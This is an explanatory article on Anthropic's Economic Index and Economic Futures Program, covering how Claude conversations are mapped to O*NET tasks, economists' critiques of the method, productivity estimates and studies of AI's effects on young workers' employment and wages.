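# Anthropic's Economic Index and Economic Futures Program

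## Anthropic's policy work before 2025 and its move into economics

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and open datasets on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for work. Anthropic published the first report in February 2025. That June it added the Economic Futures Program, which funds outside research on AI and the economy and collects policy ideas. By late 2026 the company had a team of economists, a $200 million research fund and its own proposals for US economic policy.

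Before 2025, Anthropic mostly warned governments about catastrophic risks from AI rather than its economic effects. It told lawmakers that AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon or do great damage by acting on their own. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, reports that a group of OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 because they wanted to put more weight on AI safety.

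### Catastrophe first, jobs in the background

Anthropic's concern about jobs predates the Index. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it gave two reasons to expect trouble from rapid progress in AI. The technical reason was that nobody knew how to make very capable systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. The social reason was that rapid progress would upset "employment, macroeconomics, and power structures", which could be catastrophic in itself and could also make it harder for anyone to build AI carefully.

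Nearly all of the research plan that followed dealt with the technical problem. The plan mentioned economic impact under "societal impacts", the last of six research directions. In the essay, Anthropic also wrote that if safety turned out to be easy, it might "pivot" toward helping policymakers with structural risks, since those risks would then be among the largest remaining.

Six months later the company adopted rules to limit catastrophic risks from its own models. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorts models into AI Safety Levels according to how much catastrophic harm they could do, and each higher level requires stricter security and testing. If the models' capabilities advance faster than the precautions, the company has to pause training. In the policy's first version, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale destruction that a model directly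 causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The harm could come through deliberate misuse or through a model acting autonomously against its designers' intent. Mass unemployment fits neither route, because it would come from customers using the product as intended.

Anthropic took the same position with legislators. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety and security plans. In July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as written but offered to back a version narrowed to its "safety core". Under that version, companies would have to publish a plan, the state would not dictate its contents, and a company whose plan fell short would share liability if a catastrophe followed. Anthropic wanted most of the other provisions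 removed, including a new state agency, rules on pricing and some labor law provisions. After amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. In the same letter, it ranked catastrophic risks as the most serious issue AI raised and the one markets were least likely to handle well. Newsom vetoed the bill, according to a later California State Senate press release.

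In October 2024 the company tried again with a general appeal, *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within eighteen months. It asked for transparency about safety plans, incentives to make those plans work, and rules kept as simple as possible. Its evidence was about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a closing Q&A, the company explained why it had left out deepfakes and child safety, but it did not mention jobs there or elsewhere in the piece.

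In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, groups "data collection on AI's labor effects" with transparency laws and export controls on chips. He describes these as modest steps that were all that seemed possible while AI still looked like an ordinary technology. That is a fair description of 2025, but it fits the earlier years less well, because neither the two SB 1047 letters nor the October appeal contains a request for labor data.

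### How a tool for studying chats became an economic index

Anthropic's economic work came out of its Societal Impacts team, which in 2024 built a system called Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model reads and groups conversations so that analysts see totals instead of individual chats. The paper opens with the question of how people really use AI, and its first example is which capabilities are being adopted most in the economy. AI companies have the data to answer this, but Tamkin and colleagues gave several reasons why they seldom do. Users share private and commercial information, reading chats is repetitive and sometimes distressing work, millions of messages arrive daily, and publishing the results reveals to competitors who the customers are. Clio addressed the first three problems, at a cost of about $49 for a run over 100,000 conversations. It did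 not address the competitive risk, so Anthropic still had to choose whether to publish.

Anthropic also used Clio as a safety tool, to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam and to watch for unforeseen misuse around elections and launches. Two months later, the Index used the same system. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025), the first Index paper, had five core authors, all of whom had worked on Clio. Outside economists commented on drafts, but in the launch announcement Anthropic directed people who wanted to study AI and the labor market to jobs on its Societal Impacts team.

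The study connected chats to work using O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation down into short statements of what the worker does, nearly 20,000 across all occupations. Labor economists like this level of detail because a machine rarely takes over a whole job at once. Handa and colleagues start from work by David Autor and others, from 2003 onward, that treated the labor market as a collection of tasks, each of which a person or a machine might perform. Automating one of an occupation's tasks can shrink the job, but it can also make the worker's remaining tasks more valuable and so raise demand for the worker. New technology also sometimes creates tasks that nobody did before.

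Physical therapists' tasks include treating patients by hand, teaching them how to manage at home, explaining conditions to them and keeping up with research. In the first Index data, people used Claude for a quarter of the occupation's tasks, including research and patient education, but not for hands-on treatment or home care instruction. This does not mean that a quarter of physical therapists are about to lose their jobs, or even that any of them used Claude, since a patient who asks about a sore knee can produce the same kind of conversation.

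O*NET links tasks to occupations, so once Anthropic matched a conversation to a task, it could look up the occupation's median wage and a rating of how much preparation the occupation demands. Other economists had already used O*NET to forecast which jobs AI might affect, so Anthropic could compare its counts of actual use with their predictions. But O*NET describes jobs as they are, and Handa and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of tasks cannot account for entirely new ones.

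### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's stated reason for its move into economics, in February 2025, was a shortage of facts. Economists had predictive models, controlled experiments on productivity and surveys of users. Handa and colleagues argued that none of these could track how everyday use of AI changed as models improved, and that regular measurement would give policymakers "crucial lead time". Anthropic (2025) released the dataset with the paper and asked economists for criticism. Jack Clark, a co-founder who then ran the company's policy work, told Axios (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*) that society needed information about what AI was doing to the world. Anthropic also hoped that other AI companies would publish similar data.

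This rests on the claim that AI providers can see how people use AI in ways that outsiders can't. Axios, in its own words rather than Anthropic's, put this most bluntly when it wrote that only AI providers have a direct view of what people do with their tools. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier called the lack of public knowledge striking because providers hold the usage data, and in March 2026, after the Axios article, Anthropic wrote of "information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Two months later, Anthropic (2026) connected the claim to its founding argument, saying that research on the economic effects of the most advanced models requires close contact with them, just as safety research does.

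The argument is weaker for economics than for safety. Testing a model requires access to it, but much of what matters about jobs happens at employers and shows up in payrolls and tax records that Anthropic does not have. Amodei acknowledges that governments hold types of data the company lacks. Surveys can also cover more than one provider. Handa and colleagues cite one that found that 39% of working-age American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, which no single company's logs could have shown. Only the provider, however, can see the content of conversations on its own product, at scale and month after month.

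In February the company also said that its research "doesn't provide policy prescriptions". But in June, when it launched the Economic Futures Program, Anthropic wrote that publishing data "alone is not enough" and that the next step was to discuss solutions. Albergotti reported the launch in the context of Dario Amodei's recent public warnings of heavy job losses, which had irritated the Trump administration. Sarah Heck, then head of policy programs, told Albergotti that the aim was to get more people studying the question. On the program's page, Anthropic conceded that no one entity, "including AI labs", could answer it. The plan was for the company to supply data and money and for outsiders to supply most of the answers, though a year later Anthropic was publishing answers of its own.

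### Chronology, 2025 to 2026

- 10 February 2025: the first Economic Index report and dataset.
- 27 June 2025: the Economic Futures Program, with research grants, policy symposia and more data.
- November 2025: the program's expansion to the UK and Europe, which Anthropic began with a symposium at the London School of Economics.
- 11 March 2026: the Anthropic Institute, a research unit under Clark that took in the company's economists. The date is from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026).
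- June 2026: the Economic Policy Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) proposed US policies for AI's effects on work.
- 22 July 2026: the agenda for the $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund, in Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).
- 9 September 2026: an economic scenario model running to 2030. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) describes it as an interactive tool for testing one's own assumptions.

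### Was it a turn?

Anthropic does not appear to have abandoned safety policy for economics, since its safety work continued during the same months. Ten weeks after launching the Economic Futures Program, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's second attempt at a law for the most powerful AI systems. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists seven revisions dated after the first Index report, compared with two versions before it. These revisions show that people kept working on the policy, but they don't establish that it got stricter. In early June 2026, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), the company called for a verifiable way for AI developers to slow down or pause together.

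Anthropic introduced the Economic Policy Framework alongside the Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) set out what governments should do about catastrophic risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the page that introduced both, the company presented them as "two sides of the same challenge." Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous releases. In July 2024, by contrast, it had objected to SB 1047 largely because the state could act before any harm had occurred. Its demands on safety therefore hardened as its economic work grew.

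Such rules would apply to Anthropic too. In his essay that month, Amodei compared the most advanced models to airplanes and wrote that the release of a model should be blocked or reversed if it falls short of high safety standards. A company that had lost interest in safety would have had little reason to ask for rules that could block its own products.

Anthropic's economic work grew while the company was also becoming more alarmed about safety, so the growth was not the "pivot" described in the 2023 essay. Anthropic had said it might move toward structural risks if catastrophic ones proved slight. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the catastrophic risks "are clearly here" and proposed binding regulation on that ground.

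Anthropic did give economics more attention and money in absolute terms. In 2025, by Albergotti's account, it planned 20 to 50 research grants of up to $50,000 each, or $2.5 million at most. The 2026 fund is eighty times that maximum. Anthropic's policy page gives a broader figure of $350 million for policy trials, government partnerships, nonprofits and academics. Staffing also shifted toward economics. Economic Research was one of the three teams that formed the Anthropic Institute, alongside Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Two of the Institute's three named founding hires, Anton Korinek and Zoë Hitzig, were hired to work on economics, and the Institute's May 2026 research agenda lists economic questions first.

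Anthropic seems to have started lobbying on jobs later than it started researching them. When it described its Public Policy team in March 2026, it listed safety and transparency, electricity bills, infrastructure, export controls and democratic leadership in AI as priorities, but not jobs. By June, the policy page had a passage on work and an accompanying framework.

None of this establishes that economics took a larger share of the company's effort. Anthropic was growing fast, and both kinds of work could expand without taking resources from each other. Anthropic says on its policy page that "hundreds of people" at the company guard against AI's downsides, but it gives no breakdown by team and no safety budget to compare with the $350 million. Outsiders cannot see how executives divide their time, whether the research fund's money would otherwise have gone to safety, or what the company's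 motives are. Albergotti notes that critics accuse Anthropic of using safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation, and someone who believes that will probably see the economic program the same way. Yearly figures for staff and computing power by team would settle whether economics took a larger share, but would not settle the dispute over motives.

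## How the Economic Index turns Claude conversations into data on work

The first Index paper illustrates its method with a conversation in which a user tells Claude that a game keeps crashing because the computer has only eight gigabytes of memory. Anthropic counts this conversation as computer and mathematical work. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell singled out the example when they reviewed the paper in *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*, an April 2025 episode of their podcast, Justified Posteriors. Benzell thought the classification looked like a mistake, since the user was "just playing a video game". Most of their other objections also concern a step in how Anthropic processed this conversation.

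### From a crashing game to an occupation

Handa and colleagues began with one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat app, from 16 to 23 December 2024. They left out business subscriptions and use of Claude by other software through the API. The results on occupations come from this sample, while the "over four million" conversations in the paper's abstract cover several analyses.

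A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then screened the conversations for whether each could "possibly involve an occupational task". This is a low bar. A conversation about fixing a crashing game passes because some people fix crashing software for a living.

The team then matched each conversation to a task in O*NET. The database's 19,530 task statements do not fit into one prompt, so the team had Claude arrange them in a tree, with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones below and the tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude started at the top and picked the best fit at each level until it reached a single task. Claude assigned the conversation about the crashing game to modifying software to improve performance and adapt to new hardware. Handa and colleagues found more conversations under tasks of this kind than under any other.

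The team then dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, partly for privacy and partly to reduce noise. Where several occupations share a task, they divided its conversations equally, so four occupations would get a quarter each. Finally, they added up the conversations by broad occupational group. The conversation about the game therefore counts toward "computer and mathematical occupations", although the user may never have written code.

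Claude also sorted conversations by how the user worked with it, using five patterns:

- Directive: the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- Feedback loop: the user reports results from outside the chat, such as error messages, until the task is done.
- Task iteration: the user and Claude refine a piece of work together.
- Learning: the user wants an explanation.
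- Validation: the user asks Claude to check work that already exists.

Directive conversations and feedback loops count as automation, while task iteration, learning and validation count as augmentation. The conversation about the crashing game would be a feedback loop, and so automation, if the user tried one fix after another and reported each new crash, but it would be learning, and so augmentation, if the user asked why games need so much memory.

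The boundary between automation and augmentation is blurry. Fradkin said task iteration looked a lot like a feedback loop to him. In February 2025, Handa and colleagues illustrated task iteration with a user who gets a draft marketing strategy and asks for concrete metrics. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrated the feedback loop with a user who gets an edited email and asks for a more casual tone. It is hard to see why the first request counts as augmentation and the second as automation.

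### The first results

Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 37.2% of the conversations, while only 3.4% of US workers hold such jobs. Arts, design and media came next at 10.3%. Office and administrative work, which employs about 12% of Americans, accounted for about 8%. This surprised both reviewers, who had expected AI to be good at such work.

Handa and colleagues also measured the share of each occupation's tasks that showed Claude use. About 36% of occupations showed some use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half and 4% in at least three quarters. Use was heaviest in fairly well-paid jobs such as programming, and light in both low-paid jobs such as waiting tables and very high-paid jobs such as anesthesiology.

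Augmentation accounted for 57% of conversations, made up of task iteration (31%), learning (about 23%) and validation (3%). Automation accounted for the other 43%, made up of directive conversations (28%) and feedback loops (15%).

### The economists' objections and Anthropic's revisions

Fradkin and Benzell liked the paper as description, but Benzell objected mainly to the word "economic" in the title. The gamer, he said, was "troubleshooting his consumption", and someone who wants a blog post put into Chicago style may be pursuing a hobby. Handa and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In an appendix, they classified 23% of the screened conversations as non-work and argued that most of these still corresponded to occupational tasks. For example, someone planning their own meals does what a dietitian does.

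In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) began asking Claude directly about the purpose of each conversation. Purpose is one of five "economic primitives", simple measures Anthropic gets by having Claude answer the same questions about every conversation. The others are the complexity of the task, the skill involved, how much Claude decides for itself, and whether the task succeeds. Only 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, while 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework. The screening and the questions differed from those of a year earlier, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend, but they suggest that Benzell was right to worry. Even among requests for help with software development, Claude classified only 64% as work.

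Anthropic has used the new measure unevenly. In June 2026 it analyzed computing costs and wages using only work conversations, but the January figures for each occupational group's share of use still covered all conversations, including personal ones.

Fradkin also wanted the API data, because much business use goes through the API. Anthropic added it that September. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified 77% of API use as automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. The API data also helps explain the puzzle about office work, which by November 2025 made up nearly twice as large a share of API traffic as of Claude.ai conversations. Some businesses had apparently automated office work with software that used the API, which the first report did not cover.

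The API data covers only traffic that comes directly to Anthropic, and each record is a single request and response that isn't linked to earlier ones. The January 2026 sample still did not include business subscriptions to the app.

#### Success and failure

Fradkin asked, "Where's the success button at the end?" Without one, a user who fails and gives up counts as much as one who gets the job done. The January 2026 success measure addressed this problem, and it put the success rate at 67% on Claude.ai and 49% in API traffic. The API rate fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

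Claude judges the success of its own work from the transcript alone. If the gamer leaves after one reply, Claude can't tell whether the game ran. As Anthropic pointed out, users also choose which tasks to bring. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate will look better than it would on a representative sample of work.

Still, the measure changes which jobs look affected. When Anthropic combined success rates with estimates of how much of the working day each task takes up, data entry workers moved near the top. Only two of their nine tasks appear in the data, but one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their day. Microbiologists moved down because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

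#### How many labels are right

Benzell was uneasy that people had checked so few of the labels, and the paper's appendix confirms that the number was small. Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations and judged 86% of the O*NET matches acceptable, then checked 150 labels for the five patterns and agreed with 90.7%. All of these conversations came from users who had sent in feedback, because those were the ones Anthropic's staff had permission to read. With only 150 cases, the true rate for the O*NET matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 91%, even if these users were typical.

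These errors don't matter much for the broad results. At the top level of the tree, 95.3% of the matches were acceptable, so most of the errors put a conversation under a neighboring task, and a misfiled programming question usually still counts as programming. The errors matter more for the finding that 36% of occupations use AI for a quarter of their tasks. A task counts as present once 15 conversations in a million are assigned to it. If one label in seven is wrong, there could be well over 100,000 misfiled conversations, enough to push many rare tasks over that threshold. Errors can also hide tasks that people do use Claude for. Fradkin suggested cut-offs of 100 or 1,000 instead.

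Anthropic has since adopted higher cut-offs for some purposes, including a minimum of 100 conversations when it compares the primitives across tasks. It kept the cut-off of 15 for measuring the share of each job's tasks that people use Claude for. In January 2026 it reported that Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36%, but it got this figure by combining all its reports so far. A cumulative figure can only go up, and each new sample is another chance for rare or misclassified tasks to reach 15 conversations.

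Human checking doesn't seem to have improved much either. For the new measures, a researcher compared Claude's answers with their own on what Anthropic called "a small set" of transcripts, again from users who had sent feedback. For API traffic, the company used internal and synthetic data. It discarded the questions that performed badly and claimed only "directional accuracy" for the rest. Outside data provides some support. For instance, Claude's estimates of the education a prompt requires rise with the education of workers in the matching occupation.

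The automation figure also depends on which model labels the conversations. When Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to label their August 2025 conversations, they got 49% automation. With the older Sonnet 3.7, they got 45% for the same conversations. Three months later, Anthropic reported that automation on Claude.ai had fallen from 49% to 45%, and suggested that new product features had made use more collaborative. But it had also switched the labeling model to Sonnet 4.5, and the earlier change of model had moved the figure by the same four points. The share of directive conversations fell further, from 39% to 32%, so the way people use Claude may well have changed. Relabeling the August conversations with Sonnet 4.5 would show how much of the fall came from the change of model.

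#### What "automation" means

Benzell's deepest objection was to the word "automation". He argued that economists who worry about automation are worried about lower demand for labor, which can't be inferred from the style of a chat. His example was the cotton gin. It took over the slow job of removing seeds from cotton, which made American cotton so competitive that demand for enslaved workers to grow it rose sharply. Fradkin added that someone who asks Claude to format a technical document, one of the paper's examples of a directive task, probably wrote the document.

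Anthropic has conceded much of this but has not answered it. Appel and colleagues wrote that a rise in directive use could mean displaced workers or higher demand and wages for those who have learned to delegate well. In January 2026 Anthropic separated automation from autonomy, noting that a user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph hands over the whole task but leaves Claude little to decide. It also cited the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who argue that automating part of a job can raise the worker's income, at least until the whole job is automated. But Anthropic kept the two labels, and no version of the Index measures demand for labor.

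In 2026, a Stanford group used an Anthropic pilot to study a different question about Claude conversations, and its findings differed from the Index's. According to Anthropic (2026), the group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of the conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. Many conversations that the Index would label automation may fit this pattern.

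### How allowing for failure changed the productivity estimate

Anthropic also used the success measure to revise its estimate of how much AI could raise US labor productivity, or output per hour of work. In late 2025 it had estimated that widespread use of current models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years.

For each task, Claude estimates how long a person would need alone and how long with Claude's help. On Claude.ai the averages are 3.1 hours and 15 minutes. Anthropic takes the logarithm of the ratio, weights it by the task's share of all wages and adds up the results:

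$$\text{gain} = \sum_i w_i \ln\left(\frac{\text{time alone}_i}{\text{time with AI}_i}\right)$$

It then spreads this one-time gain over a decade and adds an allowance for the extra investment that higher productivity would attract.

The sum treats every task as a success, so in January 2026 Anthropic corrected it by multiplying each task's saving by its success rate. If Claude cuts an hour's work to 20 minutes, the saving is the logarithm of three, or about 1.1. If Claude succeeds half the time, the task now contributes 0.55. The estimate for the whole economy fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 using Claude.ai data and to 1.0 using API data. Anthropic noted that even one extra point would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

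This estimate is probably still too high for the technology of the time, because it treats a failed attempt as saving nothing, when in practice someone spends time making the attempt and finding the mistake. Anthropic also tested what happens when the tasks in a job depend on one another. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. If tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another, the estimate drops to 0.8 points on Claude.ai data and 0.6 on API data, after accounting for failures. If workers can easily shift toward the tasks that AI speeds up most, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 before accounting for failures.

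A footnote in the same report shows that the estimate also depends on which tasks are counted. The original estimate used 100,000 conversations and the new one used a million, which include many more rare tasks. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, and chose that cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result of 1.8 points a year. A cut-off of 15 would have given about 5. The larger sample therefore does not independently confirm the original figure, and the choice of cut-off changes the estimate more than the allowance for failure does. Allowing for failure cuts the estimate by between a third and a little under a half, and that proportion seems more trustworthy than any of the estimates themselves.

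The time estimates are also Claude's own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found that they correlated. This suggests that Claude can tell which tasks take longer, but its estimates could still be consistently too high. All of these figures describe models and habits from November 2025, and Anthropic expected models to become more reliable on long tasks.

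### Whose work is in the data

Claude's users are unusual in how much they use it for programming. In August 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up about 36% of Claude.ai conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that economists at OpenAI and several universities published the following month, put computer programming at 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The categories don't match exactly, since Anthropic's also includes things like the crashing game and OpenAI's team counted messages instead of conversations, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. Fradkin had wondered whether people use Claude for code and other tools for other things, and many seem to. The Index is therefore a poor guide to how much of all AI use is programming.

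Timing can skew the data too. Until 2026 each report drew on samples of about a week, and the first occupational sample came from the week before Christmas. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic began sampling continuously. It found that personal use of its chat app and Cowork, its tool for delegating office work, rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Some of the earlier changes between reports may therefore be due to when the samples were taken.

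In the same report, Anthropic surveyed users about their work to gather information that sampling conversations could not provide. It invited a random sample of users in April 2026 and linked their answers to their Claude sessions from mid-May to early June. After it removed people with fewer than five sessions, about 9,700 remained. Only 12% were women. About 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Anthropic stated that the survey does not represent the general population.

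Nearly 60% of respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and 10% thought they would likely lose their jobs in that time. Those who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding work. Anthropic acknowledged that this may be because enthusiasts delegate more, but it found the same pattern after controlling for how long people had used Claude.

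The share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations, so averages from a sample with so few women lean toward delegation. A survey of regular Claude users will also mostly miss workers who have lost out to AI without using it.

### What outsiders can download and check

Anthropic publishes the Index data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, under a license that lets anyone reuse it. The files give each task's share of use and its mix of patterns. They have also covered API traffic and geography since September 2025, and the primitives since January 2026. An economist who thinks the cut-off of 15 conversations is too low can therefore apply a higher one and recount.

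People outside Anthropic can't check whether the labels are right, because the published files contain totals, not conversations. They can't, for example, read the conversation about the crashing game and decide that it belongs under a different label. Anthropic's own researchers generally can't either, since Clio shows them only totals.

The 2026 pilot loosened this arrangement a little. Anthropic let the Stanford group, an Oxford group and METR each write their own questions. It ran Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations per group. The agreements allowed the groups to publish findings that Anthropic disliked, but they received only totals, and the data again excluded business subscriptions and API customers.

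The researchers could test their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged that such errors "are hard to catch" when nobody can read the originals. In its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic warned that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even one that contains no relevant evidence. Asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

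## What the data has been used to show about jobs, wages and countries

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. People have compared the Index with this forecast ever since. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), for instance, put the forecast beside the January 2026 Index and reported that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work. The Index alone can't show that, so researchers studying employment or pay combine it with other data.

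*Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei's predictions about AI and work have also shifted. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. In May he was more hopeful, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he was gloomier again. He argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. His May 2025 forecast is the easiest to test because it has numbers and dates.

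### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's monthly records up to September 2025, which cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up. For each age band, they compared how employment in the five groups had changed since late 2022.

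Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to the least exposed. The estimate controls for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, such as a bad quarter. Older workers showed no significant gap, and salaries hardly differed between the groups.

In a later step, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Index's labels to identify whether people in each occupation mostly used Claude to automate tasks or to augment their own work. Young people's employment had fallen in the occupations where automation dominated and had grown in those with the most augmentation. This link between the labels and employment is a partial answer to Benzell's objection that labor demand can't be inferred from the style of a chat.

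The link is less consistent in later data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results every month, still shows weaker employment for young workers in occupations where automation makes up more of Claude's use, but it shows no clear pattern for augmentation. This is odd because the two shares add up to nearly 100% on Claude.ai, so ranking occupations by one should roughly reverse the ranking by the other.

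*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the team's August 2026 revision with data through June, put the shortfall at 19%. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier by the same measure. The 16% in the November version comes from a different calculation, so it isn't comparable. Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

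#### How much of this is AI?

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the study appeared. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others pointed to overhiring by tech companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer these objections fairly well. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations and when they control for remote work and exposure to rising interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

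The researchers' own caveats are more serious. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. According to the dashboard, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and the earlier declines probably have other causes. The researchers present the results as descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

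Studies that observe which firms adopt AI disagree about its role in the fall in young people's employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews several. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged workers to use AI. If AI were the main cause, the pattern should be stronger at firms that encourage its use. However, encouragement is a loose measure of use, and Danish employers may differ from American ones. The fall looks real, and AI probably accounts for some of it, but nobody has shown how much.

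### Anthropic's own test

In March 2026 Anthropic published its own study of the labor market, using a new measure called observed exposure. Theoretical exposure, which is based on what a language model could speed up, can be much higher than actual use. Observed exposure therefore counts a task only if a model could in theory speed it up and Claude already gets enough work-related use for it. This excludes authorizing drug refills, for example, because Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Fully automated tasks count in full and augmented ones count half. Anthropic then weights each task by the share of working time it takes up.

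Suppose a clerk spends half the week on data entry that Claude fully automates, 30% on letters written together with Claude, and 20% greeting visitors. The clerk's observed exposure is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.65,$$

or 65%. Of real occupations, computer programmers came top at 75%. Across all computer and mathematical jobs the figure was 33%, against a theoretical exposure of 94%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none at all.

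Anthropic combined these scores with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. It compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those with no exposure to see whether the gap between their unemployment rates had changed since ChatGPT's release. The exposed group's rate had risen slightly, but the increase was indistinguishable from zero.

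Anthropic estimated that its test would have detected a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. It also calculated that if everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in the most exposed quarter and from 4% to 13% nationally. The national rate would be within Amodei's range, so the test would easily have detected the crisis he described. It would miss much smaller changes, and it averages over the whole period since late 2022, including years when few firms used AI for much.

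It is also poorly suited to detecting the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample. If their share is similar in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall amounts to about 1.4% of the jobs there. Even if all the missing workers were unemployed, the rise in unemployment would be only just above what Anthropic could detect. But many would not appear as unemployed in those occupations, because graduates who have never had a job have no previous occupation to report, and others go back to school or take different work.

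Anthropic also measured how often young people started new jobs. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, the rate of starting work in exposed occupations was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. There was no such fall among older workers. The result was "just barely statistically significant", and surveys often record job changes wrongly. But it is in the same direction as the payroll study's result, which came from a different dataset and a different measure of exposure.

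### The wage finding

Edlich and Slok (2026), in a study from the asset manager Apollo, used the Index to reach an almost opposite conclusion. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and counted them as highly exposed if they scored at least 0.5 on a measure based on the Index. It compared pay and employment in these occupations with the rest, before and after AI use rose sharply. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the highly exposed occupations, but there was no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

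Edlich and Slok put the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a salary of around $72,000. The 6.7% therefore seems to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been, not that a raise of, say, 3% shrank to 2.8%.

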